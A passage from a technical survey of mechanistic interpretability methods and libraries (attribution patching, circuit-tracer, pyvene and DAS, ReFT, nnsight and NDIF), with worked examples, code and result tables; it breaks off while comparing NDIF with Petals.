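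Their 21 references include Nanda's write-up but no paper on saliency or integrated gradients. The older literature enters openly with a variant by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes its aim as more faithful circuits, meaning circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour on their own. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Sundararajan and colleagues for the integration step and give the formula as an average over m points between v's two values:

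score(u → v) = (u_source − u_base) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂M/∂v at v_k

This gives the correct answer for a² if m is large enough. The estimate is 8.8 with the points 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3, and 8.08 with 50 points.

Even when the integral is computed exactly, an edge's EAP-IG score can differ from the effect of patching that edge alone. For example, if v is the sum of two edges, the metric is v², and the patch raises each edge's value from 0 to 1, then EAP-IG gives each edge a score of 2, but patching either edge alone raises the metric by 1.

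| Method | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Patching both edges together raises the metric by 4, and EAP-IG divides that total between them, giving each a score of 2. This is the completeness property from input attribution. It lets EAP-IG detect both edges, which EAP misses, but a researcher who reads the score of 2 as the effect of one edge will be wrong by a factor of two.

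### Measuring the error up to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They concentrated on the five components with the largest real effects in each task and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. They also tested a correction that uses the curvature of the metric. With δ for the change in the activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives, it is

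M(patched) − M(base) ≈ ∂M/∂a · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a², the extra term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which brings the estimate from 4 to 8. Calculating the term for a component takes one more backward pass. When the change is too large for a single correction, the method can divide it into several steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
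|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |

Integrated gradients here follows a separate path for each head, unlike EAP-IG, which scores all edges along the same path. Zhang and Wang estimated that running it on the largest models would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The five-step correction is about as accurate and made the test on Llama feasible. But neither method reduced the error on Gemma's factual prompts much below 41%. With enough steps, integrated gradients would reproduce exact patching, so an error that large after ten steps suggests either that the metric bends very sharply or that integrated gradients and exact patching measured different things.

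On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads. It missed head 4.11, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a previous-token head, though Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head. The head ranked seventh by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. With the one-step correction, it rose to 12th.

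To decide which components need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. In the a² example the ratio is 4/4 = 1, a clear warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The ratio is therefore better for choosing what to check than for deciding what to discard.

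Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the rest of the network and argue that local corrections, including those of Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. For MLP neurons, they found almost no correlation between the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and that of the whole network. This is good evidence against a correction based on the neuron alone, but weaker evidence against recomputing attention patterns for queries and keys. They left the method of Kramár and colleagues out of their comparison because it scores different units.

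They also report that their correction improved results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of fixed tasks that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 for ranking circuit-discovery methods.

### Graphs of features with circuit-tracer

A single head or neuron can respond to several different things, so circuit-tracer uses learned features instead. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Mateusz Piotrowski and Michael Hanna wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows. Hanna had also worked on EAP-IG. The library implements a method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had published earlier in 2025.

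The features come from transcoders. A transcoder is a small network that takes the input of an MLP, h, and imitates the MLP's output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and training keeps all but a few of these activations at zero for any token. Some transcoders approximate the MLP of a single layer, while cross-layer transcoders also help approximate the MLP outputs of later layers.

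As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, the library then holds the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at the values they had for the prompt. With these frozen, the value p_t that enters feature t, before the function f, depends linearly on the token embeddings and the earlier features. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s → t) = z_s · ∂p_t/∂z_s

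This is activation times gradient again, but here the straight-line estimate is exact because the function is linear. If p_t = 0.5z₁ − 0.2z₂, with z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 5, the edge weights are 2 and −1, which add up to p_t = 1.

Given one prompt, circuit-tracer selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and works backwards from them with one backward pass per target. It removes the weaker nodes and edges and displays the rest as an attribution graph, on the user's computer or on the Neuronpedia website. The user labels features by looking at the text that activates them most and groups similar ones by hand.

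The graph is a hypothesis that users can test with the library by changing features during a run. In one example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the graph, and features for California in the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value.

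| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |

The result supports the idea that the model works out the state before naming its capital. However, the features took values well outside their normal range, so the test gives better evidence that they can change the answer than it does about how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

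Anthropic says its attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. Freezing the attention patterns leaves an important part of the computation unexplained. In Nanda's IOI experiment, head 9.9 mattered because the position it attended to changed with the prompt. An attribution graph can show the name passing through such a head but not why the head attended to that name. Transcoders only approximate MLPs, so each graph contains error nodes for the difference between the real and approximated outputs. When much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret, the graph may omit important mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues also had no established way to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of a task.

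By default, a circuit-tracer model is a subclass of TransformerLens' `HookedTransformer`, so users can edit any hook point as well as the features. An experimental alternative runs on nnsight, which supports more models but is slower. Hanna and colleagues cite Captum as a related library and describe TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene and Penzai as the foundation for tools of this kind.

### Attribution and internal analysis in one package

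Attribution patching needs activations from two runs and gradients from one of them. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, uses it as an example of a method that combines what existing libraries offer separately. Captum provides ready-made attribution methods, while nnsight and TransformerLens give access to internal values and leave users to write the methods. TDHook puts more than 25 methods for attribution, probing and editing in one package that works with any PyTorch model. Its interface for reading and replacing activations follows nnsight's. Poupart cites the original papers on saliency and integrated gradients, as well as Nanda.

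In Poupart's own benchmark, TDHook computed integrated gradients for several targets up to twice as fast as Captum. He also compared the libraries in a feature table, but he chose the features to show TDHook's strengths.

*Interpreto* combines ten attribution methods for text with a module that learns concepts, or recurring patterns in a layer's activations. The concept module uses nnsight to split a model at a chosen layer, and can score each concept by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output. But users can't yet apply the ten attribution methods to the learned concepts. The developers cite earlier work for each method, including the papers that introduced saliency, integrated gradients and LIME.

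CircuitKIT, the library by Seth and colleagues, finds a circuit, tests it and can then use the scores to select which parts of the model to remove, compress or retrain. It runs on TransformerLens 2 and includes 13 discovery methods. It can also create the corrupted prompts that EAP requires. Because EAP subtracts activations position by position, both prompts must have the same number of tokens, and by default CircuitKIT drops pairs whose lengths differ.

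With the methods in one place, researchers can compare them on the same task. Seth and colleagues did this for IOI in GPT-2 small, using two tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour. One gives everything outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, and the other sets it to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Method | Corrupted values outside | Zeros outside | Known heads found, of 15 | Time |
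|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

EAP-IG is CircuitKIT's recommended default, but it did no better than plain EAP here. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced its edges into a circuit with a fixed number of components. CD-T passed both tests without finding any of the known heads, because 12 of its 15 highest-ranked components were MLPs, which the original IOI study left out of its circuit. The scores also depend heavily on the settings. In a separate demonstration on the same model and task, EAP-IG scored 0.97 with corrupted values and only 0.33 with zeros.

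## Describing and training interventions with pyvene

In TransformerLens, an intervention is a Python function that the researcher writes and attaches to a hook point. With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the user instead describes the intervention as data. A configuration specifies the component to change and the operation to perform, and the user can save it and share it alongside the model. Some operations also have parameters, which the user trains while the model's weights stay fixed. The library's developers at Stanford had been training interventions to test whether a network follows a given algorithm.

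### An intervention as a configuration

The code below performs activation patching on GPT-2. As in the previous section, the base run is the one being altered, and the source run supplies the new activation.

```python
import pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",                     # residual stream
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})    # replace
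model = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

spain, italy = (
    tokenizer(f"The capital of {country} is", return_tensors="pt")
    for country in ("Spain", "Italy"))
outputs = model(base=spain, sources=italy,
                unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
model.save("./patched_gpt2")
```

The configuration specifies the layer, the component and the operation. The user supplies the token positions and the source prompt with each run, so a colleague who loads the saved configuration still needs to know which positions to use. pyvene counts positions from zero, so position 3 is the fourth token, which is "Spain" in one prompt and "Italy" in the other. Several examples in *pyvene* incorrectly call it the third token.

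Other built-in operations add a vector or noise to an activation, set it to zero, or collect it. The user can restrict an operation to a few of the numbers in an activation. For an operation that pyvene lacks, the user writes a short class, such as one that multiplies the activation by 0.3. Anyone who loads a configuration that uses this class also needs its code.

pyvene uses PyTorch getter hooks to save activations and setter hooks to replace them. A recurrent network runs the same module once for each step of a sequence, so a plain hook would alter every step. pyvene keeps a counter for each hook and intervenes only at the steps the user selects. A researcher could write such a counter by hand, but Wu and colleagues found no earlier library that included one.

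Text generation raises a similar problem because a language model runs all its layers again for each new token. pyvene can intervene at chosen prompt positions or generation steps. In one example, the developers gave TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, the opening "Once upon a time there was a". At every step, they added the word embedding for "happy" or "sad", multiplied by 0.3, to the MLP output of every layer.

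### Several interventions at once or in sequence

A configuration can list several interventions, which in parallel mode all act on the same base run. Wu and colleagues used "The capital of Spain is" as the base and replaced two activations in the residual stream at layer 3, one with the activation at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the other with the activation at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". If the two interventions combine, the model should respond as if the prompt were "The language of Italy is". "Italian" was among its five most likely next tokens.

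In serial mode, each intervention acts on a run that the previous one has already altered. The developers first put the "language" activation into the run on "The capital of Italy is". They then took the activation at the last token in layer 10 of that altered run and put it into the base run. "Italian" was again in the top five. Both examples show what the configurations can express, but they aren't strong evidence about GPT-2 because the developers didn't report where "Italian" ranked without the interventions. Path patching relies on the same kind of nesting. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which describes the theory behind pyvene, calls this a recursive interchange intervention.

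### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the study of whether a network implements a given high-level algorithm. A correct answer on every input isn't enough, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrated this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs x₁ and x₂, where 1 is true and 0 is false:

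h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the output is true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. The algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. To test whether h₁ corresponds to the algorithm's variable for p, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which sets a variable in the base run to its value in the source run. In a network, this is activation patching.

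Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, p becomes true and q is already true, so the output should be true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is false. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

The test fails because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes p and q. Rotating the hidden values back gives a first coordinate that contains only p. When that coordinate is swapped instead, the sum is 1.88 and the output is true. The network does follow the algorithm, but no single hidden unit corresponds to p.

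For a base activation b and a source activation s, the general formula is

patched activation = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and the formula replaces the base's coordinates along them with the source's. For example, if b = (1, 0), s = (1, 2) and R has the single row (1, 1)/√2, the base's coordinate is 1/√2 and the source's is 3/√2. Multiplying the difference, √2, by the direction gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). This activation, which neither input produced, matches the source along (1, 1) and the base along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1).

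### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns them:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of coordinates to swap for each variable.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the output that the network should give after the swap.
3. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches. The network's weights don't change.

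Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The natural algorithm first computes the two inner comparisons. DAS found directions for these comparisons in the network's first layer with an IIA of 100%, against about 50% for guessing. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%, and the neurons closest to the DAS solution reached 73%. These figures are the best of three attempts and come from the data used to train R, so they are stronger evidence that a good alignment exists than of how well it generalises.

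Even with an IIA of 100%, it can be unclear what a subspace represents. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. Using DAS, they found a perfect match in layer 9 for a variable that seemed to record whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". They then split its subspace almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, which showed that the subspace recorded the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

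Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS found nothing in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treated the experiment as a reassuring check, but it also shows that a trained intervention can control a network that has learned nothing, if the network has enough dimensions to search.

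pyvene includes DAS and a cheaper low-rank version. It also includes Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the number of coordinates too, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca. Researchers still use DAS, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

### Two case studies

For the first case study, Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result of the ROME paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues in about 20 lines of pyvene code. They gave GPT2-XL the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the first four tokens, which make up "The Space Needle". They then restored activations from the clean run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They restored the residual stream at each layer and position in turn, and attention and MLP activations in ten neighbouring layers at a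 time. The results matched the original, with one group of important activations in the earlier layers and another in the later layers. The reproduction is a good test of the software, but it adds nothing new about the model.

The second case study compares a trained intervention with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations. Pythia-6.9B completed prompts such as "Sarah walked because" with "he" or "she". The prompts used 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model chose the right pronoun for every prompt. At each layer and position, the developers trained a probe to predict the pronoun and a one-dimensional DAS intervention to change the pronoun to match the source name.

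The probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, while DAS succeeded at far fewer. Wu and colleagues concluded that a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the answer. With only 57 names and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe could also memorize each name's gender without finding any general representation of gender. DAS is the stricter test here because the swap has to change the model's output.

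### Representation fine-tuning

A trained intervention can also serve to improve a model. *ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, in which small trained edits to activations replace changes to the weights. Its main version, LoReFT, keeps the DAS formula but drops the source run:

new activation = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here W and b are learned, and Wh + b replaces the source coordinates Rs. The edits apply to a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt. The accompanying library, pyreft, is built on pyvene.

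LoReFT is usually compared with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's parameter count, while LoRA trained 0.826%, about 27 times as many. The instruction score is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model and task | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, common sense | 80.2% | 74.7% |
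| LLaMA-13B, common sense | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, arithmetic | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-13B, arithmetic | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, following instructions | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, language understanding | 88.2% | 88.1% |

LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer gets longer. After training on 1,000 examples for 18 minutes on one GPU, LoReFT still scored 81.9% for following instructions. LoRA has one practical advantage, because users can merge its additions into the weights and run the model at its original speed, while LoReFT's edits add a small, fixed amount of computation to each prompt. According to *HEFT* (2025), later variants adapt the method to federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data, and to learning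 several skills without interference.

*ReFT* presents these results as a challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time, since a few directions spread over many neurons can control so much behaviour. But it concedes that the edits may work by creating new causal pathways. If so, their success is weak evidence of how the unedited model works.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

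Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had raised the same problem for DAS a few months earlier. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would expect this result from patching the direction that stores x, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged and instead uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

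MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. Each MLP in GPT-2 small converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in GPT-2 small that stores which of the two names in an IOI prompt comes first. They trained one direction on the MLP neurons in layer 8 and another on the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what remained. In the table, a fall above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

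| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore considered DAS more trustworthy on the residual stream. They didn't reject the method, but wanted further evidence that the model uses the direction DAS finds.

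In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part. To show this, they applied the test to h₃ in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching h₃ itself raises it to 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone agrees is correct.

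This result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is 0.45. Makelov and colleagues defined the test as a patch along the line that this vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length one. The rescaled patch moves the output by 1.79 × 2.24 = 4, from 1 to 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would make the failure worse. The supposedly illusory direction passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector on the same line. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, so this example doesn't settle the dispute.

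The other main argument in the reply concerns the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues took an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since their own work on Alpaca had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may carry the same signal, in which case a component that removes almost half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

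The result in the first row of the table is harder to dismiss. Replacing all 3,072 activations in the MLP, including everything along the trained direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Either the direction has no role in ordinary runs, or something else in the MLP cancels it, like the two opposing units in the toy network of the first section. Either way, a researcher who saw only the result for the trained direction would overestimate what the MLP contributes. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is a real fact about the network, but it concerns how someone can control the network. Explaining how the network normally works requires more evidence, such as a comparison with patching the whole component.

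*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes a related criticism, pointing out that in DAS a successfully trained alignment counts as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' tests on untrained networks give reason to doubt that assumption when the search space is large.

### Relation to TransformerLens and maintenance

pyvene's documented ancestor is Stanford's own research code. Geiger and colleagues link to an earlier repository called InterchangeInterventions and to a pyvene notebook that repeats their equality experiment. *pyvene* cites TransformerLens only as one of several earlier libraries from which it differs. Both libraries rely on PyTorch hooks, let users pick a component by name and support activation patching, but these similarities don't show that one derives from the other. Nanda traced his version of patching to the ROME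 paper, while Wu and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Geiger and others and by Vig and others. pyvene also adds hooks to the existing PyTorch model, whereas TransformerLens originally rewrote the model.

In 2026, pyvene is still available on the Python Package Index, at version 0.1.8. Its page there, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, describes the library as "under active development". The strongest evidence of activity is from 2025, when Ecosyste.ms counted 476 commits by 17 people. Ecosyste.ms last checked on 1 September 2025, and the latest change it recorded was made that day.

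In version 0.1.6, pyvene's developers added support for Gemma 2 and for interchange interventions on sparse autoencoders, according to release notes on *Pyvene*, a page from the package-security company Safety. In Stanford NLP's *Who are we?*, they write that "pyvene is where we started" and list two later libraries, pyreft and AxBench, which benchmarks interpretability methods.

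## Running experiments on large models with nnsight

With TransformerLens and pyvene, researchers normally load the model on hardware they control. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB of GPU memory, so it fits on two of the 80 GB GPUs that well-equipped laboratories own. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB and needs at least eleven. With nnsight, a researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and run it on a copy of the model already loaded elsewhere, usually on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service from the Northeastern University team that wrote nnsight.

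Large models are hard to study even with enough GPUs. They usually run with tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix into shards and puts them on different GPUs. A hook on one GPU may therefore capture only part of an activation. If eight GPUs share an MLP with 16,000 neurons, neuron 9,000 is number 1,000 on the fifth GPU, and code that sets this neuron has to account for that. According to *NNsight and NDIF*, researchers also have to fit their experiments around other deployment details, such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). Anyone reproducing the result then has to rebuild the same environment.

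### Three neurons in a tracing context

The paper's main example changes three MLP neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The code below is a lightly adapted version.

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
units = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):   # tracing context
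    down.input[:, -1, units] = 10
    result = model.output.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(result["logits"][:, -1].argmax()))
```

The indented block is the tracing context, where the user writes operations on the model's internal values. The module `down_proj` is the linear layer that takes the MLP's neuron activations as input and converts them into an addition to the residual stream. The first line of the block sets three of these activations to 10 at the last token, and the second saves the model's output. The edit reverses the meaning of the answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". This shows that the neurons can reverse one answer, but not that the model normally uses them to represent falsehood.

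With plain PyTorch hooks and a model loaded from Hugging Face, the same edit looks like this:

```python
def set_units(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, units] = 10

layer = hf_model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(set_units)
result = hf_model(**tokenizer("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
```

The hook version is only a few lines longer, but it needs a separate function for each place the researcher wants to edit, and she has to remember to remove the hook. An edit in a tracing context applies only to that run. The larger difference is that nnsight can send the experiment to NDIF with `remote=True`. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, gives this as one reason to use the library, since the same code then runs on a much larger model.

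### The intervention graph

In the paper's design, nothing in the tracing context runs straight away. nnsight replaces basic operations, such as indexing and addition, with versions that record what the user wrote. The result is an intervention graph, which for the example contains these steps:

1. A getter carries the input of `down_proj` from the model into the user's edit.
2. The edit sets three of the numbers to 10.
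3. A setter carries the altered input back to `down_proj`.
4. Another getter carries the model's output to `.save()`.

When the block ends, nnsight inserts these steps into the model's computation and runs the two together, which the developers call interleaving. nnsight discards values from inside the block unless the user saves them.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle. An edit that reads the output of layer 10 and writes it into the input of layer 5 would create one, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. The paper therefore forbids any path from the operation that a setter feeds to the value that a getter reads. This rule has to apply to each edit separately, because across a whole experiment it would also forbid changing one layer and saving a later one, as the example does. A researcher who wants to put layer 10's output into layer 5 needs two runs, one to compute the value and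 one to use it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took their definition of a computation graph from Theano, an early deep-learning framework. Because the graph is data, a researcher can store it as a JSON file, track its versions and send it to another machine. A pyvene configuration is also data, but it names an operation that pyvene or the user has defined elsewhere, whereas nnsight's intervention graph contains the operations themselves. To record these operations, nnsight wrapped all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations. Zhengxuan Wu, who led the work on pyvene, also implemented it on top of nnsight.

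Deferring the computation makes debugging harder. The activations don't exist yet while Python is processing the block, so the user can't print one or use it in an ordinary `if` statement. nnsight can partly compensate with PyTorch's FakeTensor system, which works out the shape and data type of each result without computing it. This check can catch an attempt to add a vector of 768 numbers to a residual stream 4,096 wide before the model runs, but it can't detect that the user has chosen the wrong neuron.

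### How newer versions run a trace

Newer versions work differently. NDIF's *nnsight*, the README for version 0.6.2, describes the following sequence:

1. nnsight reads the source code of the tracing context and skips the block itself.
2. It runs that code in a worker thread, which can pause while the model continues.
3. When the code asks for a module's input or output, the thread waits until the model reaches that module. A PyTorch hook then supplies the real tensor.
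4. The code reads or changes the tensor, and the model continues with the result.

The user's code therefore runs on actual numbers, and nnsight has no obvious need to record each operation. NDIF's README for *nnsight* 0.8.4 also describes user code running interleaved with the real forward pass. Neither README mentions an intervention graph. It is safest to treat the graph as the design of the versions the paper describes, although parts of it may survive in the current code.

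The new method requires reads to follow the order in which the layers run. An intervention graph could contain a read from layer 5 followed by a read from layer 2, because neither depends on the other. In version 0.6.2, the thread waits for layer 5, and by the time it tries to read layer 2, the model has already run that layer, so nnsight raises an `OutOfOrderError`. For activation patching, the user can group several traces in a session and put an activation from the first prompt into the second.

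During text generation, a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` runs once for each new token. Because the loop has no upper limit, it keeps waiting for another token after generation ends, and any code after it in the same block never runs. If that code was meant to save a result, trying to read the result later raises a `NameError`. NDIF recommends giving the loop a fixed number of steps.

Changes in the format of a layer's output can cause errors that Python doesn't report. In the 0.6.2 README, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple whose first item is the residual stream, so the code for zeroing it is `output[0][:] = 0`. In the 0.8.4 README, the layer returns the tensor directly and the code is `output[:] = 0`. If a user runs the old code on the new output, `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch instead of the first item in the tuple. The result is the same for a single prompt, but in a batch of eight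 the code zeroes only the first, and the measured effect of the layer could be far too small.

Newer versions of nnsight also give access to values inside a module, which plain hooks cannot reach. The `.source` feature rewrites a module's `forward()` method so that users can read the result of each operation inside it, such as the attention calculation in GPT-2. TransformerLens gave access to such values by reimplementing the transformer, while nnsight works with the existing code. For lasting changes, `model.edit()` creates an edited version of the model and leaves the original unchanged, much as Penzai does.

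### How NDIF shares one model

On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher reserves GPUs, loads their own copy of the model and writes the code that runs it. NDIF keeps one copy of each hosted model in memory and runs many people's experiments on it. NDIF's *The Fabric* notes that a single task may take only a fraction of a second, so reserving whole machines for it would waste most of their capacity.

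*NNsight and NDIF* describes a system in which the user's computer sends the intervention graph to a web server, which passes it to the first of the machines holding the model. That machine forwards the whole graph to the others, each of which has only a slice of the weights. The machines run the model and the edits together. The first machine then collects the results, and nnsight downloads them into the variables the user saved.

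Users can keep these downloads small by calculating the result on the server. Here `john` and `mary` are the token numbers of the two names in an IOI prompt:

```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    difference = (logits[john] - logits[mary]).save()
```

This returns one number. Saving the residual stream after every layer of Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 4.1 GB for a 1,000-token prompt (16,384 numbers per token × 1,000 tokens × 126 layers × 2 bytes). Garçon's probe functions could also calculate summaries on the server to avoid transferring this much data.

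Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name Garçon and the volunteer computing system Petals as the most similar earlier work, though they don't claim descent from either. Garçon let researchers run arbitrary Python code on the server, which could change the weights or interfere with someone else's experiment, so each user needed a separate instance of the model. That is expensive but workable inside one company. NDIF serves strangers, so it uses intervention graphs, which contain a limited set of operations and leave the shared model unmodified. Users who work with the weights get a copy of them.

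The newer way of running a trace weakens this contrast. If the server runs the user's Python code instead of a graph of recorded operations, it needs another protection, such as a limit on which functions the code can call. Neither README explains what NDIF does about this.

### Timing tests

To measure remote execution, the developers timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI prompts, first on a machine with four H100 GPUs and then through an NDIF server. They used models from Meta's OPT family of language models, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

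| | On the researcher's own node | Through NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | Time grows almost in proportion to model size | Negligible, because the model is already loaded |
| Activation patching | No network delay | Adds a roughly constant delay at every model size |

In this set-up, remote execution saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, probably because NDIF users don't have to wait for the model to load. The threshold therefore depends on how many experiments a researcher runs each time they load a model. If loading takes 60 seconds and each remote request adds 2 seconds, NDIF is faster for a researcher who runs ten experiments but slower for one who loads the model once and runs 500. A queue on a busy server would add further delay. These timings don't matter to someone who can't load the model at all. When nnsight runs on the researcher's own node, it is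 about as fast at patching as the other libraries.

The second test compared NDIF with Petals. In Petals, volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers and pass activations from one computer to the next. Researchers run their own code on their own machines, so to patch a layer, they have to download the residual stream, change it and send it back before the model can continue.

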